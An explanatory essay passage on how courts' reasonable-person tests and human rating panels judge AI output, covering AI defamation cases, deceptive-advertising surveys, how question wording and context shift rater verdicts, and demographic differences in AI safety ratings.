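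Georgia's test for defamation is whether a statement could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts about the plaintiff" (quoted in Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). The judge applied this test to "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position", and Riehl's position was unusual. He had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had been warned repeatedly about errors, and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's data (Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). The ABA Journal reports that an expert for OpenAI also testified that the output contained contradictions and other red flags.

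The ruling applies less to other people if the reasonable reader shares more of Riehl's knowledge. A survey of the general public would have been little use in *Walters*, because the target population was people who had already caught ChatGPT making things up. The judge also wrote that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". This raises the question of whether users ought to check what a chatbot tells them, which a survey could not answer by measuring how many do.

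Goldman remarks that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, such lawsuits have no future. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the court's assumption to become harder to defend as people come to rely on AI at work and in daily life, because they may then believe its answers despite the disclaimer. That possibility is a good reason not to treat the Georgia ruling as a lasting finding about users.

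Later American courts have been reluctant to extend *Walters*. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss a claim by the activist Robert Starbuck, who alleges that Google's AI tools falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. Citing *Walters*, Google argued that a court should ask both whether a reasonable reader would be misled and whether the actual recipient believed the statement. Adams replied that Delaware law does not require proof of the recipient's belief. On the reasonable reader, *Walters* had relied on evidence about what Riehl knew and saw. Starbuck's case had no such evidence yet, and nobody had established which disclaimers Google showed to which users. The ruling leaves open whether a reasonable reader would have believed the accusations, because the judge had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true at that stage.

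In a similar case in Illinois, Google argued that disclaimers keep ordinary users from taking its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). The court let part of the case go ahead and treated whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as disputed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Google's argument is about ordinary searchers, not a sceptical journalist, so a survey could test it. An expert could show the same summary to two random groups of searchers, only one with the disclaimer, and compare how often each group believes the summary's accusation. If they believed it equally often, the disclaimer would be a weak defence.

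English courts would be less receptive to such a survey. Judges decide what a publication ordinarily means by reading it themselves, and they do not admit evidence of how real readers understood it. Survey evidence could still matter to whether the publication seriously harmed the claimant's reputation, which the claimant must show. Tedone notes that this would be hard to show if the only recipient didn't believe the statement.

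### The reasonable consumer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, set out its test in its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something likely to affect their choices. If a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group. The EU's guidelines adjust their average person in much the same way.

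Under the FTC's policy, misleading a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough to make an advertisement deceptive. Suppose a health chatbot's advertisement says "built with doctors", and a fifth of likely users conclude that a doctor checks each answer. The company can't defend itself by proving that the other four-fifths understood correctly. It could argue that the mistaken fifth were unreasonable, but the dispute would then be about how people should read the advertisement rather than how they do read it.

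Courts that hear advertising disputes between competitors also accept evidence that far fewer than half of consumers were misled. In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), a federal appeals court held that a survey in which 15% of respondents were misled was sufficient evidence that an advertisement was misleading. An AI developer that considers its advertising misleading only if it misleads a majority of respondents could therefore pass its own test and still lose in court.

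### When a survey counts as evidence

None of these AI laws mentions surveys as a way of applying its test. Whether a panel's verdict counts depends on who makes the decision and on the general rules of evidence.

| Test | Who decides | Survey evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Digital forgery (US) | Jury, or a judge sitting alone | The judge may admit or exclude it |
| Notice from a companion chatbot (California) | Operator first; judge or jury if a user sues | The judge may admit or exclude it |
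| Obviously AI (EU) | Provider first; then national authorities and courts | Guidance in difficult cases |
| Deepfake (EU) | Publisher first; then national authorities and courts | No specific rule |
| Defamation (US) | Judge decides whether a reasonable reader could take the statement as fact; a jury may decide whether readers would | Possible, but neither *Walters* nor *Starbuck* turned on it |
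| Deceptive advertising (US) | FTC, judge or jury | Common, and sometimes essential |

The entry for "obviously AI" comes from EU consumer law because the Commission wants its average person to be interpreted consistently with that law's "average consumer". The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices states that the average consumer test "is not a statistical test" and leaves judges to work out the typical reaction. In *Gut Springenheide* (1998), a case about claims on egg boxes, the Court of Justice allowed a national court to order an opinion poll if it had particular difficulty in deciding. A provider that has tested its chatbot on a panel therefore has useful evidence to show a regulator, but the regulator may still disagree with the panel.

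American jurors can also decide without a survey. In *Hamling v. United States* (1974), an obscenity case, the Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude a survey of San Diego residents. It held that jurors may draw on their own knowledge of the average person's views, as they do when they apply the reasonable person standard in other areas of law. A defendant in a forgery case may likewise have no right to show the jury a panel's results.

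Surveys matter most in advertising disputes between competitors. If an advertisement is literally false, a judge can usually determine that without asking consumers. If it is literally true but misleading, the competitor normally needs evidence of how consumers understood it, usually from a survey. An expert presents the results, and under the federal rules of evidence the judge must first be satisfied that the expert's methods are reliable. Judges often let the jury hear about a survey with moderate faults and decide how much weight to give it, and exclude a survey with serious faults. The guide by Diamond and colleagues helps judges distinguish moderate faults from serious ones.

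A judge will check early on whether the survey covered the right target population. For an advertisement, this is usually the people likely to buy the product. For a public chatbot in the EU, it is the intended and foreseeable audience. Leaving out part of the population is generally worse than including people outside it, because an analyst can set aside extra answers but cannot recover missing ones.

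The survey usually also needs a control group. Its respondents see material that is as similar as possible but lacks the disputed feature, so the expert can subtract the effects of guessing and existing beliefs. Suppose a companion chatbot has a woman's name and photograph, and 45% of users say it is human. In the control group, which uses the same chatbot named "AI assistant" and without a photograph, 20% say so. The name and photograph then account for the difference of 25 percentage points.

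That subtraction would be wrong under SB 243, where the test is whether the chatbot misleads people, whatever the cause, though it would be right if somebody claimed that the name and photograph were deceptive. Some of the 20% may have taken the chatbot for human because it writes so fluently, and the operator shouldn't be able to subtract them. A better control for SB 243 would be a plainly mechanical system that follows a script, since anyone who takes that for a person is probably guessing or not paying attention.

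The expert must also avoid leading questions such as "Did the chatbot make you think you were talking to a woman?", which encourages respondents to say yes. A better question is "Who or what do you think was replying to you?", especially if respondents may say that they don't know. Neither the respondents nor the interviewers should know who is paying for the survey or what it is meant to prove.

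Even a survey without these faults can fail if the judge considers the consumers' belief unreasonable. In *Becerra v. Dr Pepper/Seven Up* (2019), a shopper argued that the word "diet" on a soft drink falsely promised help with losing weight, and cited a survey in which many consumers expected that help. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, holding that reasonable consumers understand "diet" to mean only that the drink has fewer calories than the regular version.

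## How the question and the information given change the verdict

Even a neutrally worded question can determine a panel's verdict. Suppose an evaluator is checking whether an image generator's pictures break a rule against graphic violence. She could ask raters whether a picture shows blood, whether it breaks the rule, whether it disturbs them, or whether it would disturb most people. The panel might answer yes to some of these questions and no to others about the same picture. Its answers might also change if she told the raters who had made the picture or why.

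### Marking features and judging violations

Many rules say that anything with a certain feature is a violation. It seems safe, then, to ask raters only whether the feature is present and let a computer apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this shortcut and found that it produces more violations than asking people about violations directly. They invented four rules, each with three forbidden features:

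| Rule | An item breaks the rule if it... |
|---|---|
| Office or school dress code | shows a lot of skin; has text, graphics or images on it; or includes short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | is high in sugar; contains a significant amount of fried food; or has less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | is large; is not well groomed; or appears aggressive |
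| Comments on a forum | is negative about race, religion or another sensitive characteristic; threatens a person or group; or uses obscene language |

For each rule, the researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments that arguably had at least one of the rule's three features. In one condition, 20 people per item said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. If a person said yes to any feature, the researchers counted that person as finding a violation. In the other condition, 20 different people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. The two conditions should give the same result, because the rule depends only on the features.

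A photograph might show sweetened cereal with a few slices of banana. Of the 20 people who mark features, eight say the meal is high in sugar and seven say it has less than a full serving of fruit, with three saying both. Nobody marks fried food. The twelve people (60%) who mark at least one feature count as finding a violation. Of the 20 people who read the school's rule, only eight (40%) say the meal breaks it. If the majority decides, the school has to ban the cereal based on the first group's answers but can serve it based on the second's.

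With 20 raters on each side, a gap of that size could be chance on one photograph, but not over 2,000 items. Ignoring direction, the average gap was about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and dogs. Most gaps ran in the same direction, with the feature route giving more violations. When opposite gaps cancelled out, the average difference was less than 8 points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. On individual items, the gap was statistically significant for 37.8% of all meals and 63% of the more contentious ones, but only 3.5% of comments.

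Part of this could arise because three questions give a hesitant rater three chances to say yes. If raters wrongly said yes to each absent feature 10% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, 27% of them (1 − 0.9³) would appear to find a violation in a meal that had none. But people who had read the rule also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often, which the extra chances can't explain. That evidence has a weakness, since someone who has just allowed a meal has little reason to mark features that would ban it. Balagopalan and colleagues tested the order of the questions on part of their data, and asking about features first made no significant difference to the verdicts on violations.

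Another possibility is that the people marking features knew too little about the purpose. How much skin counts as "a lot" depends on whether the clothes are for an office or a beach. To test this, a third group marked features after learning, for example, that the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". Their answers still differed significantly from the direct verdicts under all four rules. For meals and dogs, the extra context made no significant difference to the feature answers.

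The researchers recruited all participants through Mechanical Turk and filled the conditions by releasing batches of work one after another, which is weaker than random assignment. They found the same gap after controlling for age and gender, though they had this data for only some participants.

Their explanation is that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because wrongly saying that somebody broke a dress code may hurt that person, while wrongly calling a skirt short is harmless. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that in close cases people usually judged that the item did not break the rule, but the experiments did not test it separately.

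The gap also appears in AI systems trained on the labels. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct verdicts. Classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and misclassified more permitted items as violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For forum comments, replacing feature labels with direct verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from moving to a larger model.

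This test counts the direct verdicts as the right answers, so a classifier trained on different labels was likely to do worse. That is fair if the aim is to reproduce how people enforce a rule, but less obviously so if the rule's author wants strict enforcement. A company that forbids its chatbot to explain how to make explosives does not want raters to give a borderline reply the benefit of the doubt, and it might choose the feature question for that reason. Balagopalan and colleagues accept that the correct way to reach such judgments is an open question, but they ask developers to publish the wording they gave to raters. Without it, nobody can compare violation rates between companies.

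### Written rules and raters' own views

An evaluator who asks about violations must also decide whose idea of a violation the raters should use. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, describe two options. To learn what people believe, a team should invite raters' own views and treat disagreement as a finding. To apply one policy, a team should write it down, tell raters to set their own views aside, and treat disagreement as a sign that the policy is unclear or that someone misread it. They complain that most teams choose neither and end up with labels that mix the policy with raters' opinions in unknown proportions.

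To illustrate the difference, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. (Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, extends the kappa statistic to more than two raters.)

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
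| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The middle row should worry anyone who writes instructions for raters. These raters had a definition and a question about criteria, yet they agreed no more than the raters who gave their personal feelings, and the posts that divided one group did not differ systematically from those that divided the other. An evaluator who summarises a policy in a sentence and asks whether a chatbot's reply is "safe under our policy" is probably collecting opinions too.

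The high agreement in the last row shows that detailed guidelines can get people to apply the same test, but not that the test is a good definition of hate speech or that the public would accept it. Guidelines also never cover everything. Röttger and colleagues point out that raters fill the gaps with their own judgment, and the finished labels don't show when this happened. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording the guidelines behind each label. A reviewer could then find the replies that raters flagged when no guideline applied.

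The right option for an evaluation depends on why the raters' judgment counts, which is the question Coyne raised. Raters who are extending the designers' judgment to new cases need the designers' rule in detail. But if their answers are meant to show what a community thinks, giving them a detailed rule would hide that.

Even raters with detailed guidelines may not be judging violations in the sense used by Balagopalan and colleagues, who classify all of these questions about hate speech as questions about features. Their reason is that a moderator could agree that a post meets the definition and still hesitate to say that its author has broken the rules. Raters with the same guidelines might therefore answer "Does this reply meet our definition of medical advice?" and "Does this reply break our rule against medical advice?" differently. Neither experiment compared these two kinds of question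 with equally detailed guidelines, so the size of any difference is unknown.

### "Harmful to you" and "harmful to others"

Raters who give their own views can report their own reactions or predict other people's. "Does this offend you?" is a perception question, and a sincere answer can hardly be wrong. "Would most people be offended?" is a second-order question, about other people's answers, so it has a factual answer that a rater can miss.

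Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, asked both kinds of question about AI output. They recruited 637 people and showed each of them about 50 images from a set of 1,000, which image generators had produced from prompts that looked innocent but tended to yield harmful pictures. Raters scored how harmful they found each image, and how harmful others would find it, from 0 to 4. In every group, the average score was higher for harm to others:

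| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |

The choice of question affects how divided the panel looks. Black and white raters differed by 0.39 points on harm to themselves but by 0.19 on harm to others, so an evaluator who asked only about harm to others would have seen about half the disagreement.

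The raters may also have overestimated how much others would mind. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which analyses ratings of the same 1,000 images, reports that in all three age groups harm to self averaged about 0.96 and harm to others about 1.28. If "others" means people like the rest of the panel, the raters should have predicted the panel's own average for harm to self, and their predictions were about a third too high.

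But the question in *Whose View of Safety?* asked how harmful or offensive "any other people" would find the image, and a rater who took this literally would think of the most sensitive viewer imaginable. In their comments, some raters did worry about particular viewers, such as people who had lived through the September 11 attacks and women whose colleagues had sexually harassed them. Asking about "most people" would discourage that reading, so these results can't show how raters would have answered that question.

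These results also can't show what either question would produce by itself, because the same people answered both, and seeing two similar questions together may encourage people to answer them differently. A better test would give each question to a separate random group. It is also unclear which question produces more agreement. Wang and colleagues' published agreement scores are higher for harm to others (0.66 against 0.57), but they write that raters were more consistent about harm to themselves.

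When an evaluator can reach the target population, the first-person question is usually better. To find out whether an image would offend most adults, she can ask a representative sample of adults whether it offends them, so nobody has to guess. The second-order question is more tempting when she can't ask the people concerned, for example because they are young children and the image is violent. She should still report adults' answers about children only as predictions.

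Jurors in an obscenity case like *Hamling* have to say what the average person thinks, using only their own knowledge of other people. In copyright cases, courts often leave it unclear whether jurors should report their own reaction or an imagined observer's.

### Arnstein v. Porter

That copyright test comes from *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), in which the songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of stealing his tunes. A federal appeals court divided such cases into two questions. The first is whether the defendant copied at all, which experts may help answer by analyzing the works. The second is whether the defendant took enough for the copying to be unlawful. For this question, the court ruled out experts and relied on the ordinary observer, asking whether Porter had taken "so much of what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners" that he had wrongfully appropriated something of Arnstein's.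 Many American courts still follow this approach and call the second question "substantial similarity".

Jurors are supposed to answer the second question only by comparing the two works. But by that point in a trial, they may have heard how the defendant copied, how long the original took to make and how much money its creator lost. In *Judging Similarity*, Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) tested whether people can ignore such information.

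In the first experiment, 152 people rated the similarity of eight pairs of images from 1 to 7. The instructions, modelled on those that juries receive, told everyone to base their answers entirely on the works themselves. Half also read that the creator of the second image had copied the first, and the other half read that the creator had not known about it. The average rating was 4.61 among people who were told of copying and 4.28 among the rest. The difference was largest for two pairs of rugs, while a pair based on the painting *American Gothic* got almost identical ratings either way. Without the two rug pairs, the overall difference was no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

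In the second experiment, everyone saw the same pair of photographs and was told that the second was a copy and that a court could make the copier pay if the works were substantially similar. Some people read that the original photographer had spent about two months on the shot, and others that it had taken about ten minutes. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average rating was 7.2 in the two-month group and 6.7 in the ten-minute group. In the two-month group, 29% of people gave a 9 or 10, compared with 20% in the ten-minute group.

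Of two other groups, one read that the copy had cut sales of the original by more than 60%, and the other read that it had not affected sales. Their ratings didn't differ. Only 141 people were in these groups, compared with 352 in the groups that read about effort, so the study could have missed a small effect of lost sales. The researchers dropped the sales question after seeing early results and recruited more people for the effort question. The effort result was only moderately strong (p = 0.03), and adding participants partway through makes it somewhat less reliable.

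Balganesh and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who know that one image is a copy may look harder for similarities. This would account for the first experiment but not easily for the second, where everyone knew about the copying and only the photographer's effort varied. In that experiment, people may have thought it worse to copy two months' work and rated the photographs as more alike because they wanted the copier penalized. Participants in both experiments rated similarity without having to say whether it was substantial, so the results show that ratings shifted but not how many verdicts would change.

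The material being judged can also contain irrelevant information. American law gives a song two copyrights, one for the composition (melody, harmony, rhythm and lyrics) and one for the recording, which covers features such as tempo, key and instruments. Few jurors read music, so in a dispute about compositions they usually listen to recordings. The legal scholar Jamie Lund ran an experiment on this problem, described in a review on Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend new scholarship. Participants heard pairs of songs from real lawsuits. One group heard each pair in a similar style, with the same tempo, key and instruments, while the other heard the same compositions in different styles.

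For one pair of songs, 86% of people who heard matching performances found them substantially similar, while 85% of those who heard differing performances found that they were not. According to the experiment's web page, *Music Copyright Project*, the pair came from a lawsuit over "Thank God I Found You". The effect was weaker for the second pair, "Feelings" and "Pour Toi", which a real jury had found to be similar. Performance apparently matters most when the compositions are neither nearly identical nor clearly different, which is also when a jury's verdict is hardest to predict.

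Lee and Moshirnia, in *Is the Lay Audience Real or Fake?*, suspect that the way lawyers present a case has a similar effect. A copyright owner's lawyer points out the similarities to the jury, and they hypothesize that this makes people find substantial similarity more often. The verdict would then reflect a "litigation audience" rather than an ordinary one. Their abstract describes an experiment to test this but gives no results. They say they may argue that courts should overrule *Arnstein* if the results support the hypothesis.

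### The same picture by a person or an AI

*AI Artists on the Stand* (Avery and Schuster, 2025) applied this line of research to AI output. Avery and Schuster told 397 Americans about a company that wanted an advertisement in the style of a fictional painter, Jessica Cassatt. In one version the company hired a human designer, and in the other it used an AI art generator. They reminded all participants that copyright doesn't protect an artist's style and had them compare Cassatt's painting with the advertisement. Both images were the same in each version.

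On a scale from 0 to 6, participants' agreement that the works were substantially similar averaged 3.32 when they were told an AI had made the advertisement and 2.60 when they were told a person had. Their agreement that they would find infringement if they were on the jury averaged 3.20 for the AI and 2.35 for the person. Both averages were in the "agree" half of the scale for the AI and the "disagree" half for the person. A second study, in which the company was a small business, found differences of about the same size, although all the averages were in the "disagree" half.

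Participants also answered a simpler question about how much the advertisement resembled the painting. The average rating was 4.10 when the creator was an AI and 3.81 when it was a person, a smaller difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that the creator's identity affected people's idea of what counts as "substantial" more than it affected what they saw, although Avery and Schuster did not directly test whether one effect was larger. Participants also considered the AI version less ethical and thought it had taken less effort, and both beliefs could make someone more willing to find against the company.

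The effect of the information given to a panel therefore depends on the question. A panel that knows an AI made the picture may answer nearly the same as an uninformed panel when asked about resemblance, but noticeably differently when asked about infringement.

### Contamination or relevant evidence

Under current copyright law, such influences should not affect judgments of similarity. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the US Supreme Court rejected the idea that copyright rewards hard work, so a juror should not find two photographs more alike because one took two months to make. The owner must also prove copying and substantial similarity separately, so a juror who rates two works as more similar because they know one was copied is counting the same fact twice.

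To deal with this, Bartholomew (2020), in *Copyright and the Brain*, proposes that jurors judge similarity at the start of the trial, before they hear days of testimony about anything else. He cites brain research indicating that people react to art quickly. The change should keep information about effort and lost sales from influencing the jurors' judgment of similarity. It would help less with Lund's problem, because hearing a misleading performance earlier does not make it less misleading.

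Bartholomew would also admit surveys of a work's audience and let experts explain which parts that audience is most likely to notice. Letting experts do this conflicts with Lee and Moshirnia's concern that pointing out similarities makes people find more of them. An expert who points them out might lead jurors to hear similarities that an ordinary audience would not. A survey avoids this problem as long as nobody coaches the respondents.

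The opposite answer is that the information is relevant because the question was never only about perception. The test in *Arnstein* was whether the defendant had "wrongfully appropriated" something. Before the experiments, Balganesh had argued that similarity serves as a proxy for how wrongful the copying was, and that courts should say so openly. On this view, a juror who considers the photographer's two months of work is doing the job properly. *Judging Similarity*, which he co-wrote, says the law could either try harder to keep out moral intuitions about effort or accept them.

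The second course has a serious drawback because somebody must decide which intuitions to accept. Many people may feel that copying a painstaking photograph is worse than copying a snapshot, and a legislature could reasonably write that into law. But Avery and Schuster's participants also had feelings about AI, and a court that accepted every moral intuition would have no obvious reason to exclude those. Avery and Schuster decline to call the bias unjust, though they regard the creator's identity as legally irrelevant. As long as *Feist* remains good law, the case for treating effort as a contaminant is stronger.

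Outside copyright, what a panel should be told depends on what the person imagined by the standard would know. In *Walters*, the court asked about a reasonable reader in the actual reader's position, so his experience of ChatGPT's errors was relevant. In the image study by Wang and colleagues, raters saw the prompt above each picture. One prompt was "Red paint over man sleeping", and a rater commented that without the explanation, people would take the paint for blood. An evaluator who wants to know how the picture would strike people on social media should hide the prompt, because they won't see it there, but has to show it to find out whether the generator handled the user's request responsibly.

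When it is unclear whether to give a panel some piece of information, an evaluator can show it to a random half of the panel and publish both results. A company worried about a lawsuit should pay particular attention to the informed half. If it asks people whether its advertisement resembles an artist's painting without telling them that an AI made the advertisement, it may measure the resemblance well but still underestimate its chance of losing, because the jury will probably know.

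## How raters' background and politics shift verdicts

People given the same question and the same information can still split along social lines. A well-known demonstration used a video that the US Supreme Court thought reasonable people could interpret in only one way.

In 2001, police near Atlanta tried to stop Victor Harris for driving 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone. He fled, and after about nine miles Officer Timothy Scott deliberately rammed his car. The crash left Harris paralysed from the neck down, and he sued Scott for using unreasonable force. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the Supreme Court decided for Scott without a trial. Courts may do this only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side, and eight of the nine justices thought video from the police cars met this test. Justice Stevens watched the same video and disagreed. The majority posted it on the Court's website,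 saying it was happy to let the video "speak for itself".

In *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009) responded with an experiment. They showed the video to about 1,350 Americans drawn at random from a diverse online panel of 40,000. Participants first read the facts that both sides accepted, including that Scott knew the ramming could kill Harris, and then watched the chase as if they were jurors.

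About 75% agreed that the danger Harris posed justified ending the chase in a way that put his life at risk, and 74% thought Harris was more at fault than the police. They were more divided about whether the police should have chased him at all, with 45% saying that it wasn't worth the danger to the public. The averages below show agreement that the force was justified, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree):

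| More supportive group | Average | Less supportive group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.55 | Black | 3.51 |
| Republicans | 4.82 | Democrats | 4.07 |
| Conservatives | 4.80 | Liberals | 4.01 |
| Hierarchical values | 4.73 | Egalitarian values | 4.14 |
| High school or less | 4.61 | Bachelor's degree or more | 4.10 |
| Income of $50,000 or more | 4.54 | Income under $35,000 | 4.25 |

The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so no group in the table disagreed on average, although Black participants came very close to an even split. Majorities against the Court appeared only when Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to combine characteristics. They estimated that 65% of people like Linda, an imagined Black liberal Democrat from the Northeast with a modest income and strongly egalitarian values, would reject the use of force. The estimate was 58% for people like Bernie, a left-wing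 white professor in Vermont, and only about 12% for people like Ron, a rich white conservative from Arizona. These percentages are the model's predictions. Only about 80 participants (6% of the sample) were African American, and few of them can have resembled Linda in every respect.

Three-quarters of the study's sample reached the same conclusion as the Court, so a blogger who had worked on the case overstated the findings in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe* by summing up a draft as showing that the Court had privileged "a conservative white male view". Older participants also thought Harris's driving was about as dangerous as younger ones did, which is evidence against Justice Stevens's explanation for the disagreement. He suggested that his younger colleagues found the chase frightening because they hadn't learned to drive on two-lane roads.

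### When the dissenters have something in common

Kahan and colleagues argue that the Court was wrong to call the minority's view unreasonable, even though most people would have sided with the Court. In almost any lawsuit, a few people will see the facts oddly, and a judge can safely ignore them if they have nothing in common. But the people who rejected the use of force in this case tended to share values and experiences, including experiences of the police. Kahan and colleagues think that by ruling that no reasonable juror could agree with them, the Court insulted an identifiable group, denied its members the chance to persuade other jurors, and made it harder for them to accept the law as their own.

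They suggest that a judge about to make such a ruling should first try to picture the jurors who would disagree. The ruling can go ahead if the judge can picture only random individuals, but if a recognisable group comes to mind, the judge should look for another way to decide the case. They accept that the Court may have had other good reasons for its decision, such as the need for consistent rules about police chases. They also don't claim to know what a real jury would have decided, because real jurors hear more evidence and discuss it.

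One objection is that people who share values can also share a mistake. Kahan and colleagues themselves explain the split by people's tendency to see facts in ways that suit their own group, and this tendency affects the majority too. They answer that a jury's purpose is both to be accurate and to produce verdicts that a divided public can accept.

That answer works for some AI evaluations, but not for questions of fact, such as whether a drug dose is safe. If a quarter of raters find a chatbot's joke degrading, and most of them belong to the group the joke is about, an evaluator can't dismiss them as unreasonable just because the other three-quarters disagree. Similarly, if a company claims that no reasonable person would take its companion chatbot for a human, a survey in which 75% of people agree would not establish that, and the company should find out who the other 25% are.

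### Who calls a chatbot or an image unsafe

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) also describes two studies that found social divisions among people who label abusive posts on social media. In 2022, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that raters' backgrounds and beliefs were related to whether they considered anti-Black posts offensive, but less closely related to how they judged vulgar posts or posts in African American English. In 2021, Deepak Kumar and colleagues studied 17,280 raters and found that LGBTQ+ people were more likely than others to call a post toxic. People who often saw others being targeted online were less likely to call a post toxic, which suggests that familiarity with abuse doesn't always make raters stricter.

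Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected similar ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. One part of the dataset has 990 conversations, each rated 60 to 70 times by people in the US and India. For the other part, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with the usual three to five. They had aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, which combined three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories.

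For each of the 350 conversations, raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. The researchers counted a rater's overall verdict as "unsafe" if the rater said yes to any of them. As in the dress-code experiment, this gives a hesitant rater many chances to flag something, so the 33% rate of "unsafe" verdicts is hard to interpret. Comparisons between groups are more informative, because everyone answered the same questions.

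In one conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence explains the difference, which is plausible. But they chose this conversation as an illustration, and with so few raters in each group, the true gap could be anything from about 7 to 60 percentage points.

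The image study described in the previous section had a larger panel. *Whose View of Safety?* reports that the researchers divided people by gender, three age bands and five ethnic categories, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 combinations through Prolific, a website for paid research. People from 20 to 30 of the combinations rated each image. The differences between broad groups were real but modest. If you picked a woman's rating and a man's at random, the woman's score for harm to herself would be higher about 55% of the time. For a Black and a white rater, the Black rater's score would be higher about 57% of the time. For the youngest and oldest age bands the figure was 50.3%, almost what chance would produce, although with almost 32,000 ratings even that difference was statistically significant.

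Some combinations of characteristics mattered more than the broad categories. The researchers divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a score above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Black raters as a whole scored 1.12, but those aged 18 to 27 scored 1.39, those aged 28 to 43 scored 1.30, and those aged 44 and over scored 1.06. An evaluator who recruited only older Black raters would have missed much of what distinguished the younger ones. Even the cohesive groups were far from unanimous, since agreement across the whole panel was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

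The researchers also simulated how these differences would affect the small panels that companies normally use. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everybody else, and counted the images that the first five would usually flag as unsafe and the second five would usually pass. Among 450 images that raised concerns about bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5% or 6%) that the other panel passed. The share would probably be lower for ordinary output, because the researchers had selected images on which trained raters were split.

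### Separating groups from individuals

A difference between two groups of raters may only reflect which individuals signed up. Suppose 25 people from each of two groups judge the same 350 conversations, and the first group flags 40% of them while the second flags 50%. Each group supplies 8,750 ratings. If all these ratings were independent, the gap of 10 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points and would be strong evidence that the groups differ.

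Ratings from the same person aren't independent, because some people are strict about everything and others let almost everything pass. If individuals typically differ from their group's average by 20 points, the margin of error on the gap between groups is about 11 points, and the whole gap could be due to chance. Recruiting more people would reduce that margin, but asking the same 50 people to rate another thousand conversations would hardly help.

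A multilevel model allows for this by estimating the differences between groups, individuals and conversations at the same time. In a simplified form, the model that Homan and colleagues used is

rating = α + αᵢ + γⱼ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ + ε

Here α is a baseline, αᵢ is how much stricter rater *i* is than others with the same background, and γⱼ is how unsafe conversation *j* tends to look to everyone. Each X is 1 if the rater belongs to a given group and 0 otherwise, the β in front of it is the difference associated with that group, and ε is whatever remains. Because the model accounts for which ratings came from the same person, its uncertainty about a group depends on how many people are in the group and how much they vary. Homan and colleagues also included combinations, such as being both South Asian and a woman, in case the combined effect of two characteristics differed from the sum of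 their separate effects.

Homan and colleagues fitted a model to ratings from 252 people on all 1,340 conversations. Neither race nor gender made a clear difference by itself when the other characteristics were held constant, but some combinations did. South Asian women were less likely than white raters to call a conversation safe. The odds of an "unsafe" rating were about half as high for East Asian women as for white men. They also report a strong effect of age, but their text and chart caption contradict each other about whether older raters were stricter or more lenient. Some groups were very small, with only ten Indigenous raters.

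A model that included only individual raters and conversations accounted for 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding the raters' backgrounds and the phase of data collection raised this only to 60.4%. Background and phase on their own accounted for 28%, but phase was associated with the largest differences, so the share due to background must be smaller.

### Why a group label says little about one rater

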